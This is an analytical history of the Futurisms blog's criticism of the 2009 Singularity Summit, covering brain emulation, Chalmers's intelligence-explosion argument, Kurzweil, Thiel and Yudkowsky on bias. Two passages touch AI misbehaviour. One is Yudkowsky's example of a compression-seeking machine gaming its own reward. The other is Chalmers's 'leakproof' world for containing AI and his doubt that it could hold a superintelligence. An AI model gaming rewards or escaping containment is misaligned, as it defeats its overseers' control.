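# The New Atlantis's Futurisms blog on the Singularity Summits of 2009 and 2010, and the replies

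## The blog, the Singularity Institute and the summits

The editors of *The New Atlantis*, an American quarterly on technology and society, started the blog Futurisms in 2009 to criticise transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go far beyond present human bodies, minds and lifespans, and related movements. Ari Schulman, an assistant editor at the journal, covered the Singularity Summit in New York live from the hall on 3 and 4 October 2009, posting criticisms of the talks on the blog. Supporters of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the organisation behind the conference, replied. The best known of them was Michael Anissimov. The dispute continued through the next summit, held in San Francisco in August 2010.

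### What people meant by the Singularity

The Singularity is a predicted time when machines more intelligent than people make technological change too fast to foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term. Vinge (1993) told a symposium co-sponsored by NASA that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon after. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk in July 2010, Vinge (2010) stood by his earlier dates, saying he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

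Enthusiasts used the word "singularity" in several senses. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for the magazine Reason, recounts how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, sorted these senses at the 2007 summit. Vinge's followers stressed that people can no more predict what a far greater mind would do than an ant can picture human plans. Another school followed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated the exponential growth of information technology and expected people to merge with their machines before 2050. Yudkowsky traced a third idea, the intelligence explosion, to the mathematician I. J. Good. In this process, machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Yudkowsky pointed out that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would get through a year of thinking every 31 seconds.

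An objection to one of these ideas may not apply to the others. At the same meeting Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, objected that progress does not accelerate everywhere. He said that world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year for a century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil replied that his claim was mainly about information technology. Norvig's figures count against extending Kurzweil's curves to the whole of life, but they have little bearing on Good's argument, which requires only one machine that is good enough at designing its successor. Yudkowsky has since written on his website that the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

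*What is the Singularity?* (2010), a text that circulated on blogs, lists several proposed routes to such a machine: artificial intelligence, brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering, and very fine brain scans followed by emulation. The last, called whole brain emulation, means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. It took up a good part of the first day in New York.

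### The Institute and its conferences

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its main goal was "to ensure the creation of beneficial AI", according to a press release that Yudkowsky sent to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006). The Institute wanted to create what it called Friendly AI, a highly intelligent machine whose goals are reliably good for people. Ronald Bailey explained the worry behind the name in a second report for Reason, which *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) quotes at length. A machine that hated no one might still kill people because it had a use for the matter they are made of. A careless intelligence explosion would then be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future.

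Bill Joy, formerly chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, had argued for leaving such machines unbuilt. His proposal is called relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up the development of a dangerous technology. Bailey doubted in 2007 that anyone could permanently stop ill-intentioned people or groups from building an AI in secret, and concluded that everyone should hope the Institute would build one first. Much of the Institute's case depends on the claim that relinquishment would fail, because if it could work, racing to build a friendly machine would look reckless.

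The Institute presented itself to the public through the summits. Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the first, a free one-day event on 13 May 2006. The hall held around 1,800 people, according to the listing michaelroyames posted in *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006). Tyler Emerson, then the Institute's executive director, complained two weeks after the event, in a comment under *More conference notes*, that a few hundred seats had stayed empty, which still suggests an audience of well over a thousand.

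In 2007 the event ran for two days at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, explained that the Institute had kept the price at $50 to draw a large crowd. Abate (2007), in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, expected more than 700 people, but Bailey put the turnout at about 600. The third summit shrank to one day in a small theatre in San Jose. *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), the notice for it, said that earlier summits had succeeded with the media but not with donors, so entry now cost "actual money", and that two donors would together add two dollars to every dollar of ticket sales.

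By 2009 the summit's price had risen and its programme had grown, but its audience had not grown steadily since 2006. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the Institute's own archive, has 15 entries for 2006, 15 for 2008 and 31 for 2009.

The New York meeting was the first on the East Coast. A July press release from the Singularity Institute (2009) gave the venue as Kaufmann Hall at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in Manhattan. Myers (2009) reported in the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence* that a weekend ticket cost $498, about ten times the 2007 price. Myers put attendance at more than 800, as did David Orban of the website Singularity Hub in a review reprinted in *Singularity Summit 2009*, while Bailey put it at about 900.

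Only part of the two-day programme was forecasting. Kurzweil spoke twice, and Yudkowsky and his colleague Anna Salamon set out the Institute's fears. But there were also talks by Ed Boyden of MIT on controlling neurons with light, Michael Nielsen on quantum computing, Ned Seeman on DNA, Brad Templeton on robotic cars and the psychologist Gary Marcus on the defects of human memory. David Chalmers, a philosopher of consciousness, and Robin Hanson, an economist, took part, as did the investor Peter Thiel, who by Myers's account had given the Institute more than $100,000. The July press release also listed Philip Tetlock, who wrote a book on how good expert political judgement is, but he is missing from the final programme.

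Opinion outside the summit was less enthusiastic. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended, told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity. But two hedge fund managers had flown in from London because they thought it vital to their long-term investments.

Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, acquired the summit from the Institute in December 2012. The following month, MIRI (2013) explained that the Institute's new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was meant to avoid confusion between the two organisations.

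### The launch of Futurisms

*The New Atlantis* takes its title from Francis Bacon's 1627 fable about a society that lives by science. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, in Washington, published the journal at the time. According to a note on the masthead of The New Atlantis (2010), Bacon's book offers no obvious answers and "perhaps it seduces more than it warns", an ambivalence also present in the blog.

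*Introducing Futurisms*, The New Atlantis' launch post for the blog, is undated, but Schulman referred to it on 3 October 2009, so it went up by then. The post promised "civil skepticism" towards transhumanism and related movements for two reasons. The first was technical, that many of the futurists' claims seemed to rest more on wishes than on a rigorous assessment of what is possible. More important, according to the post, the futurists' picture of the human person and of political community was "shallow, solipsistic, and utopian".

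These doubts are hard to reconcile, because someone who thinks the machines will never come has little reason to fear the politics of the people waiting for them. The post also conceded that many readers considered this fringe silly or even crazy. It argued in reply that the movement's hopes are connected to the central aims of modern science, which go back to Bacon and Descartes, so a critic of the fringe is also examining something in the mainstream. It added that a few of the hopes might come true even if most did not, which could be enough to disrupt human life. The post also claimed that even pursuing these hopes has a downside, but did not say what it is.

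I think most readers would find the argument from partial success the better one, because they can accept it without deciding how much of modern science Bacon is responsible for. It also let the editors write together even though they disagreed about whether a Singularity is possible, as the later exchange with Anissimov showed.

*Critiquing the Project to Reengineer Humanity*, a post in the religious journal First Things, took its title from the blog's tagline. It recommended the blog warmly but found the phrase about the central aims of science too general. The transhumanist Kyle Munkittrick, an opponent of the blog, wrote that nearly every post made him bang his head against the desk, but "out of respect and not fury".

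### The people

Adam Keiper co-founded *The New Atlantis* in 2003 and edited it, according to American Purpose's *Adam Keiper*. Schulman credited him with the launch post, which names Schulman and Charles T. Rubin as the blog's two lead authors. Rubin taught political science at Duquesne University and had written for the journal since its first issue. His book against transhumanism, *Eclipse of Man*, came out some years later, as The New Atlantis' *Our new book on transhumanism* announced.

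In his first post, which The New Atlantis (2009) published on the opening day of the summit, Schulman described himself as a computer scientist by training who had studied at the University of Texas and worked as a software developer. He joked that he was writing from a conference full of "fellow computer nerds". In its notice of the coverage, The New Atlantis (2009) mentioned that its staff had also blogged live from a Foresight Institute conference five years before, with a few of the same speakers.

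Anissimov, a science writer who had run the blog Accelerating Future since 2006, was also an officer of the Singularity Institute, which he defended. Sentient Developments' *Michael Anissimov guest blogging in June* (2009) lists him as the institute's Media Director in May 2009, and Danaylov (2010), in *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*, lists him in the same post on 30 June 2010, about six weeks before the San Francisco summit. The two biographies share some wording, but the later one had been updated with a newer figure for visits to his blog. He also helped to run the New York meeting, and Cobb (2009) interviewed him as one of its organisers in October 2009. His role doesn't make his arguments worse, but it does mean that his replies came from a host of the event under criticism.

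Sentient Developments reports that Anissimov shared much of Joy's alarm about advanced technology but thought the relinquishment Joy favored was infeasible. He wanted people to speed up the development of beneficial technologies, above all Friendly AI, and use them against the dangers of the others.

### "Why Minds Are Not Like Computers"

Several of Schulman's objections in New York rest on an essay he had published the previous winter. *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* (Schulman, 2009) begins with how engineers build computers, in layers that run from transistors up through machine instructions and programming languages to the windows on a screen. They design each layer so that a person can explain everything that happens on it without looking at the others. A programmer can therefore treat the layer below as a "black box", knowing what it does and ignoring how. Suppose a boss wants his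 books in alphabetical order, and a worker receives the job as a long list of steps such as "compare these two numbers". The worker can carry out every step correctly without learning that the numbers stand for titles.

Schulman reads the history of AI as a retreat down the supposed layers of the mind. Researchers in the 1950s tried to write down the rules of reason. Their successors turned to general learning techniques that bore little resemblance to the tasks at hand, and by 2009 some enthusiasts hoped to copy the brain neuron by neuron. That plan works only if a neuron is a black box whose behaviour the copyist can reproduce accurately enough. But nobody designed the brain, so nobody is entitled to assume that it divides neatly into layers. No designer can supply the neuron's specification, and observation can never make it certain. Small inaccuracies matter, because a copied processor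 that got each operation right 99.9 percent of the time would make millions of errors in a program of billions of instructions. Schulman suspected that the copyist would have to go below the neuron, perhaps as far down as elementary particles.

The essay reports Kurzweil's answer that a lower level would add only a decade or two of delay. The two men disagree here, and the essay does not settle the question. Schulman does not call a thinking machine impossible. He rejects the philosopher John Searle's conclusion that no computer program could think, and he grants that copying at a very low level "may indeed prove possible". But he objects that such a success would fall far short of AI's original goal, which was to describe the workings of the mind so precisely that a digital computer could reproduce them. Conscious Entities' *On the level about computers and minds* (2009) summarised the point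 more bluntly, saying that at these low levels the attempt has already failed, because even a working simulation would leave the higher levels unexplained. An engineer who only wants a working mind could accept all of this and still try to build one.

Schulman's last warning in the essay, which is harder to dismiss, was that people who built an intelligence without understanding it would have "no idea how to control it" and could not improve it or apply it to anything useful. The concern about control was close to the Singularity Institute's own reason for existing. The claim about usefulness has held up poorly, since the neural networks of the 2020s do a great deal of useful work that their makers cannot fully explain.

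## The first day in New York, 3 October 2009: can a mind be built or copied?

Schulman's essay had asked whether engineers could copy a mind from the bottom up without understanding it, and several speakers on the first day in New York took up the same question. In a summary that evening for The New Atlantis (2009), a disappointed Schulman called most of the talks "rather dry and technical" and complained that many speakers seemed to have reused a lecture from elsewhere, adding a few words about the Singularity at the start and end. He made exceptions for Michael Nielsen on quantum computing, Juergen Schmidhuber on creativity, a conversation with the mathematician Stephen Wolfram, and David Chalmers, whom he liked best by far. In his live posts for The New Atlantis, he passed over Anna Salamon's opening speech on the intelligence explosion as fairly standard and Ned Seeman's talk on DNA as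 a sidetrack, and he did not cover Gary Drescher's lecture on game theory.

### Copying a brain

Anders Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, spoke second, on a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation. Schulman was keen to hear the talk because half of his own essay covered the same subject, but he was still setting up his computer and admitted he was a little distracted. He wrote that the talk seemed "mostly like a hodgepodge and not really a roadmap".

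Another attendee, Bryan Bishop (2009), took down much of the talk nearly word for word in *Singularity Summit: Exchange Notes?*. Sandberg described emulation as "engineering without understanding". Someone copying a brain has to know how its parts behave, but doesn't need a theory of memory or intelligence. First someone scans the brain, then software turns the images into a model of cells and connections, and a computer runs the model.

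Sandberg described the state of the art at each stage. Experts roughly agreed that the scan must resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, according to the attendee who started the thread in which Bishop posted. A brain of 1.4 litres contains about a thousand billion billion boxes of that size. Some microscopes could already resolve finer detail, but only in specks of tissue. A machine at Texas A&M, which photographs tissue as a knife shaves it, had scanned an entire mouse brain at the coarser resolution of a light microscope. The methods for turning such pictures into a model still needed a great deal of development, and graduate students did some of the tracing by hand. The largest simulation so far had 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses, the connections between neurons. A human brain has several thousand times as many neurons.

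The talk was a roadmap, with stages, a target for the first stage and a report on progress, so "hodgepodge" was unfair. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a long version in 2008. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers describes that version as grounded in neurobiological evidence and says that Sandberg and Bostrom thought sufficiently detailed emulation might be possible within decades. He was a little sceptical of that estimate, but expected success within centuries.

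Sandberg said he did not know how fine a level of detail the copy would need, which was the point Schulman's essay had pressed hardest. He hoped that the brain shows what physicists call scale separation. The molecules in a gas move in complicated ways, but their motions average out into pressure and volume, and an engineer can work with those and ignore the molecules. If something similar happens in neurons, a copyist can stop at the level of cells. The gas is also a good reply to Schulman's argument that nobody may assume layers in a brain that nobody designed, because nobody designed gases either, and they divide very well into layers. But physicists had to discover those layers, and no one had yet done so for the brain. Sandberg himself treated whether the brain has them as an open scientific question.

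In *Singularity Summit 2009*, the science blogger Razib Khan found the field "a bit more brute force" than he had imagined. Randal Koene spoke next on why people need emulation, but did not persuade Khan that it deserved more attention than piecemeal improvements to existing brains.

Ed Boyden wanted to alter brains, and he raised the same problem of the level at which engineers should begin. Schulman, in his post for The New Atlantis, recognised this as the central question of his own essay. In Boyden's method, a virus carries a gene from a green alga into chosen neurons, which then fire when blue light falls on them. He showed a blind mouse that could find its way through a water maze after the treatment.

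Schulman objected to an answer Boyden gave in the discussion afterwards. A questioner worried that tyrants would get enhancement first and asked whether people should work on their character instead. Boyden answered that the brain is an integrated system, so improving one thing improves everything. Schulman replied, with some sarcasm, that the cleverest people are not always the most emotionally intelligent. He was right to object, because connections between circuits can spread harm as easily as benefit, and a better memory would not stop someone from being a tyrant.

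### Machines that learn

Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee wanted to imitate the cortex, the brain's outer layer, without copying any particular one. He asked who in the hall expected artificial general intelligence, a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind, within ten years. Schulman estimated in The New Atlantis that about a fifth raised their hands, and Arel was surprised there were so few. He then described a system that finds patterns in visual input. It had learned to tell smiles from frowns through examples and correction of its errors.

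Schulman saw no evidence in this that general intelligence was near. He added that programs had been correcting themselves in this way since the 1960s, though the newer ones were far more powerful. He was right about the date, since no such machine had appeared by the end of 2019. The age of the principle has turned out to matter much less, because the strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that learn by repeatedly correcting their errors, on a scale nobody in the hall had seen.

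Schmidhuber offered a theory of what a learning machine should seek. Compressing data means finding a pattern that allows a shorter description. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) defines curiosity as the desire for data that the observer can learn to compress better, because it contains a regularity the observer did not yet know. Television static is boring because it has no pattern to find, and a nursery rhyme is boring to an adult who found its pattern long ago. Data holds our attention when it lies between these extremes, where we learn fastest. Schmidhuber applied this theory to infants, mathematicians, composers and comedians, and thought that a machine with the same drive could do science and make art.

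Schulman enjoyed Schmidhuber's talk but "frankly thought it was mostly bunk", and his live post in The New Atlantis ran under a headline accusing Schmidhuber of asking too much of compression. When the videos came out in November, he still recommended the talk to readers as lively, "if silly". Khan thought it was probably his favourite talk of the summit.

Yudkowsky raised a more precise objection from the floor. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make progress in compressing what it observes. It could build a box that encrypts a long, monotonous string of ones and zeros with a secret key, so that the string looks random, and later reveals the key. The apparent noise would then become very easy to compress, and the machine would get a large reward. It could repeat this forever and learn nothing about the world. This is a serious problem for giving an AI such a goal, as Schmidhuber proposed.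 It is less serious for the theory as a partial account of human curiosity, although most people would soon get bored of watching the box. Looks (2010) published two caveats about the principle in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers admitted to the audience that he was an outsider. He laid out I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion as a formal argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. The talk led to a long paper, *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), which gives the argument in its fullest form.

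It distinguishes three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". Defeaters are anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

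Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will be an AI. The second is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. A critic can deny that the brain is a machine or that anyone will manage to emulate it, or can say, with John Searle, that an emulation would only behave as if it had a mind. Chalmers sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that merely acts superintelligent would still transform the world.

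Schulman's doubts about neurons bear on the premise that we can emulate a brain, but they do not refute it. He had allowed that copying at a very low level might work, and Chalmers allows centuries for the engineering. The evolutionary argument has a subtler weakness, which Bostrom and Carl Shulman pointed out in a commentary on the paper. Intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Anyone able to ask how hard it is to produce intelligence must live where it evolved, so its evolution here is poor evidence that it is easy to produce.

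Whether the second premise holds depends on how people create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to produce something more intelligent. A learning algorithm is probably extendible, but ordinary human reproduction is not. Brain emulation is not extendible on its own either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Schulman's essay had made nearly the same point about improving a mind that nobody understands. Chalmers thinks there are ways around this. Emulated researchers on fast hardware might find an extendible method themselves, or someone might modify an emulation until it improved.

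One attendee, in the blog post *David Chalmers* (2009), found everything plausible except the assumption that intelligence above the human level is possible. Chalmers answers in the paper that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. That seems right, although it makes AI+ likely without showing that people can build it.

The third premise is the weakest. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the first gain is 10 percent, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, and there is no explosion. Chalmers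 himself calls this possibility perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that small differences in ability can make large differences in what people design, and he compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. The comparison makes the thesis believable over a short range but is little help in judging whether it would hold for 49 generations in a row.

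Even a real explosion in one ability might not improve others. A machine could keep getting better at programming without getting any better at settling a war. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, because people may choose not to build AI+, or the first AI+ may see that a cleverer successor is not in its interest.

Schulman wrote that Chalmers "cut right to the core of the salient issues" in deciding whether the Singularity will happen. David Wood, a blogger far friendlier to the summit, quoted that judgement with approval. In *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, Wood (2009) called Chalmers the star speaker of the day and said the talk had made him sit bolt upright. Schulman, a sceptic, and Wood, an enthusiast, could both admire the talk because it set out the claims each of them had to defend.

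Schulman also called Chalmers's remarks on ethics "rather suspect", without elaborating. He probably meant the second half of the talk. Chalmers said he would bet on simulated evolution, and proposed to run it inside a "leakproof" virtual world. Programs would compete and grow more intelligent while people watched from outside, and no information about the watchers would get in, so the programs could not learn to manipulate them. According to Popular Science's report, *Singularity Summit 2009*, people could steer the process by driving anti-human tendencies to extinction. If the programs surpassed human beings, people could shut them down, live as their inferiors or join them. Chalmers favoured joining them, by replacing a person's neurons one at a time with digital parts while the person stayed awake.

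Martin Budden, commenting under Wood's post, called the caging of intelligent beings repugnant. The objection is especially awkward for Chalmers, who believes that a machine with the same computational structure as a human brain would also have consciousness and understanding. So he can't easily justify deleting a world of programs as intelligent as people because they turned out badly.

Chalmers's 2010 paper is more guarded than his talk. He now thought that a virtual world would almost certainly fail to contain a superintelligence that wanted to get out. He also restated the argument so that it no longer depends on intelligence being a single thing, only on there being some ability that can be used to create more of itself. The blogger who doubted AI+ had understood Chalmers to expect the Singularity to take centuries, but the paper allows for centuries only to be cautious. Chalmers put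 the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. In his later reply to critics, he supported the first premise mainly with emulation and secondarily with evolution.

### Would a working copy explain the mind?

Kurzweil spoke last, without a prepared text, and ran twenty minutes over. Schulman, writing for The New Atlantis, compared him to a king who comes down after the play to give his judgement. Much of what Kurzweil said came from his books, but he also answered Chalmers on emulation. He said nobody was claiming that people would simply emulate a brain and have AI, and that the work of engineering the brain would let them understand intelligence.

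Schulman asked how a copy of the lowest level would make the higher levels intelligible. It would not do so by itself, just as a clerk can copy out a book in a language he cannot read. Sandberg had told the same audience that morning that emulation could go ahead without high-level understanding. Kurzweil needed to explain how copying would lead to understanding, and by Schulman's account he did not.

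Chalmers later gave part of an answer in his reply to critics, where he suggested that brute-force emulation might come first and theory afterwards, once researchers could experiment easily on the copy. An emulated brain would not explain anything by itself, but researchers could stop it, remove one group of cells, and run it again from the same moment, which no one can do with a living patient. Boyden was already doing a rough version of this in animals by switching chosen neurons on and off to see when the brain needed them.

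Nobody has emulated a human brain as of 2026. Sandberg had joked that emulation set a deadline for everyone else in AI, and the other approaches are well ahead. They advanced through machine learning, a route Chalmers had left open while doubting that anyone would succeed by writing a mind's program directly. Trained networks also allow a cleaner test of Schulman's question than a brain does, because their makers can read every number inside them, change one and run the system again. Researchers have explained some of what these networks do in this way, but complete access to the lowest level has not given them a full account of the higher ones.

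## The second day in New York, 4 October 2009: critics, economic growth and extinction

After a dry first day, Schulman expected more from Sunday. He wrote in The New Atlantis that the programme listed talks on the movement's philosophy and aims, and that Kurzweil would answer the critics of the Singularity.

Schulman skipped the first few short talks and arrived for a panel on the future of scientific method. Its moderator, James Jorasch, asked whether scientists should drop their own work and devote themselves to AI. Michael Nielsen replied that most of them had no skills to contribute. Jorasch proposed retraining them, and the audience was rapturous, according to Schulman's account in The New Atlantis (2009).

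The applause bothered Schulman again during the next talk. Gregory Benford, an astrophysicist and novelist who also chaired a company that sold genetic tests and matching supplements, described flies bred for long life that were still mating at ages when ordinary flies are dead. People cheered when David Rose, who was helping Benford with questions, said that ageing was sending everyone in the room "to hell in a handbasket". In his post on the talk for The New Atlantis (2009), Schulman wondered whom they thought they were "sticking it to". A commenter suggested it was everyone who wants the status quo, "which is most of the world".

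### Kurzweil's answer to the critics

Kurzweil began by responding to critics who doubt what computers can do, listing things that computers now did but critics had once said they couldn't. He added that people stop being impressed by an achievement once they understand it, as they had with genome sequencing. Schulman granted both points in The New Atlantis (2009). He agreed that the "argument from incredulity" is weak and has often turned out wrong, but thought Kurzweil should have asked whether the Singularity, too, would seem mundane once it arrived.

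Kurzweil's answer has held up well. In 2009 the best human players of the board game Go could still easily beat any program. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, enough for a gold medal. Forbes (2009) reported that Kurzweil expected machines to overtake human intelligence in 2029, and that others expected it to take another 40 to 100 years.

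Still, a list of failed predictions shows only that "no computer has done it" is poor evidence for "no computer will". It doesn't rebut a critic who gives a reason for the limit, as Schulman did in an essay about copying a brain whose layers nobody designed. A computer's victory at Go has no bearing on that argument.

Schulman complained that Kurzweil was "picking really low-hanging fruit" and never took on the smartest critics. He doesn't name any, so the complaint is hard to check, but Kurzweil did have better opponents to answer. Peter Norvig had used growth figures to argue against him in 2007, and Chalmers had told the same audience the day before which steps of the argument a critic could deny. By Schulman's account, Kurzweil instead repeated his book, including the graphics.

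### Could people give the technology up?

Kurzweil also gave three arguments against relinquishment, which Bill Joy had proposed in an essay written after meeting him. Kurzweil argued that it would deprive people of great benefits, that only a totalitarian government could enforce it, and that it would drive the work underground. He found the last two arguments in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Schulman suggested that Kurzweil reread the book, but did not answer the arguments.

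The loss of benefits would not rule out a ban if the danger were extinction, because preventing extinction could be worth that loss. The two arguments about enforcement are better. A lenient ban would leave secret laboratories running, while a ban strict enough to find them would mean spying on everybody. The strength of these arguments depends on how easily people can hide the technology. A few people could culture a virus in a back room, but training a leading AI model in 2026 takes data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could look for without searching anyone's home. That would change if training needed far fewer chips.

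MIRI, the Institute's successor, has moved towards Joy's position and now favours an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. Its head, Malo Bourgon, discussed the idea on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

Kurzweil proposed instead that people hold good values now, so that future machines would follow them. But well-meaning engineers can build a machine that does not share their values. Anna Salamon had opened the summit by arguing that almost any powerful AI would be lethal unless someone specifically designed it not to be.

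### Thiel's case for speed

Peter Thiel asked the audience to raise their hands for the dangers that worried them, and Schulman estimated the results in The New Atlantis. The smallest share, about 10 percent, feared that robots would kill people, a film version of the danger the Institute existed to prevent. About 15 percent feared a totalitarian state armed with new technology, and 20 percent feared a war in the Middle East made worse by such technology. Runaway biotechnology worried 30 percent, and the same share worried that the Singularity would take too long, an option that also drew laughter and applause.

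Thiel thought that delay might be the worst danger. He argued that all credit is a claim on the future. A firm that borrows $100 and promises to repay $105 in a year can pay the extra $5 out of growth if its income rises. If its income stands still, it has to cut something else or default. When a whole economy borrows in the expectation of growth that doesn't come, the claims add up to more than it can pay. Thiel therefore described the recent financial collapse as a technology crisis. In his view, global stability depended on a "Good Singularity".

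Schulman compared this to telling a poker table that his pair of threes should beat a flush because he had already allocated the winnings to next month's rent. Thiel was making a practical point, that people who have made such promises had better work on keeping them. The comparison would refute him if he had argued that growth must come because people need it. He did overlook the option of promising less. Credit does not require the whole economy to grow, since a lender can live on repayments from borrowers who spend a little less than they earn, but it causes trouble when debts grow faster than incomes.

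More questioners lined up for Thiel than for any earlier speaker, including Kurzweil. Schulman joined them, holding his laptop in one hand and typing with the other, and asked what would happen when growth reached its limits. Thiel said there might be another collapse like that of the previous two years. Schulman asked whether that meant there were no limits to growth, and Thiel answered that if people hit other bumps in the road, they would have to deal with them at the time. Schulman tried once more, the audience grew restless, and he sat down. Afterwards he thought of a better question, which was why anyone should hurry to innovate if collapse was coming eventually.

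A commenter, addressed as Glen in the reply, answered that a more advanced civilisation could deflect a meteor or deal with a pandemic. The reply was that Thiel had been talking about economic collapse, which was true. A simpler defence of Thiel is that a later collapse is better than an earlier one if people live well in between and are richer when it comes, just as medicine is worth taking even though everyone eventually dies. This defence fails if borrowing against growth makes the eventual collapse much larger, which was the possibility Schulman needed to press.

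Thiel also predicted that there would be no more bubbles for twenty years. He said the economy would either boom continuously or stay bust, because people had become too aware for the old cycle to continue. The forecast runs until October 2029 but has already failed. Bitcoin lost more than 80 percent of its price in the year after December 2017, climbed to a new peak in November 2021, and lost over three quarters of that within about a year. The American economy has neither boomed continuously nor stayed bust. It grew for more than a decade, went into a short recession when the pandemic struck in 2020, and recovered.

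Another commenter disputed Thiel's account of the past. Thiel had said that people once expected Americans to become rich and bored, but that real wages had not risen since 1973 and people worked many more hours. The commenter replied that pay had risen dramatically when health insurance and other benefits were included, and that the total cost of an employee had risen 17 percent in four years. The commenter added that average annual working hours had fallen from 1,888 in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008.

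The figure for hours contradicts Thiel, unless he meant the hours of whole households, in which many more women had taken paid jobs. The figure for pay is weaker evidence against him, because wages can stay flat while benefits grow, and it is unclear from the comment whether the 17 percent allows for inflation. Even if both corrections are right, Thiel's larger point still holds. A fall of 96 hours in 35 years is about 5 percent, far short of the life of leisure that people were worrying about in 1965. Schulman noted that the first issue of the journal *The Public Interest*, published that year, carried essays on that problem.

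### The conjunction fallacy

Yudkowsky spoke on why people neglect the risk of extinction. His main example was the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Suppose that, of 1,000 women who were all outspoken philosophy students and campaigned against discrimination, 20 are now bank tellers, and 15 of those 20 are active feminists. A woman picked at random has a 2 percent chance of being a bank teller and a 1.5 percent chance of being a feminist bank teller. The second chance can never exceed the first, whatever the numbers, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

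The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave 88 students a description of a woman named Linda, and 89 percent ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". Yudkowsky (2006) drew on this experiment in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a book chapter about extinction.

Schulman called the example ridiculous. "Plausible does not mean probable", he wrote in The New Atlantis (2009). People believe a story more readily when it gives reasons for what happened, because they understand that effects have causes, which he considered very rational. On this view, the students were judging how well a description suited Linda.

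That suspicion is reasonable about Linda, but it can't explain another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments described in the chapter, which had no story and no cause to understand. They told 125 students that someone would roll a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times. Each student chose a sequence and would win $25 if it turned up. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The shorter sequence has a chance of 2 in 243, or about 0.8 percent, of starting on any given roll, and the longer one has a chance of 4 in 729, or about 0.5 percent. Whenever the longer sequence appears, the shorter one has appeared too. Yet 65 percent of the students bet on the longer one, probably because it looks more like the output of a mostly green die.

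Schulman's remark about causes does help explain a third result. One group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break, and gave a higher probability. The invasion supplies a reason for the break, so the longer story is easier to believe. Perhaps mentioning the invasion also reminded the second group of a danger the first had overlooked. In that case the mistake was the first group's, because its estimate was too low.

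The fallacy is a problem for futurists as well as for their critics. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence needs three premises, and if each has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only 73 percent. The chance of extinction, by contrast, rises with each added danger, because any one disaster would be enough. With seven independent dangers of 10 percent each, the chance that at least one strikes is 52 percent. Yudkowsky reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things are all true and underestimate the chance that at least one is. Correcting for both errors would make a listener more worried about extinction in general and more suspicious of any detailed account of how it will happen.

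### Reason, values and football

Yudkowsky ended by asking why the nation spent millions on football and so little on existential risks, and concluded that people are crazy. Schulman objected that people disagree about what the existential threats are, and must settle this through politics and persuasion because it involves values "beyond the reach of mere rationality". He also thought Yudkowsky's picture of people as irrational and stupid was far too simple. Finally, he saw nothing wrong with football, because a society that spent all its money on preventing extinction would lose sight of what it lives for.

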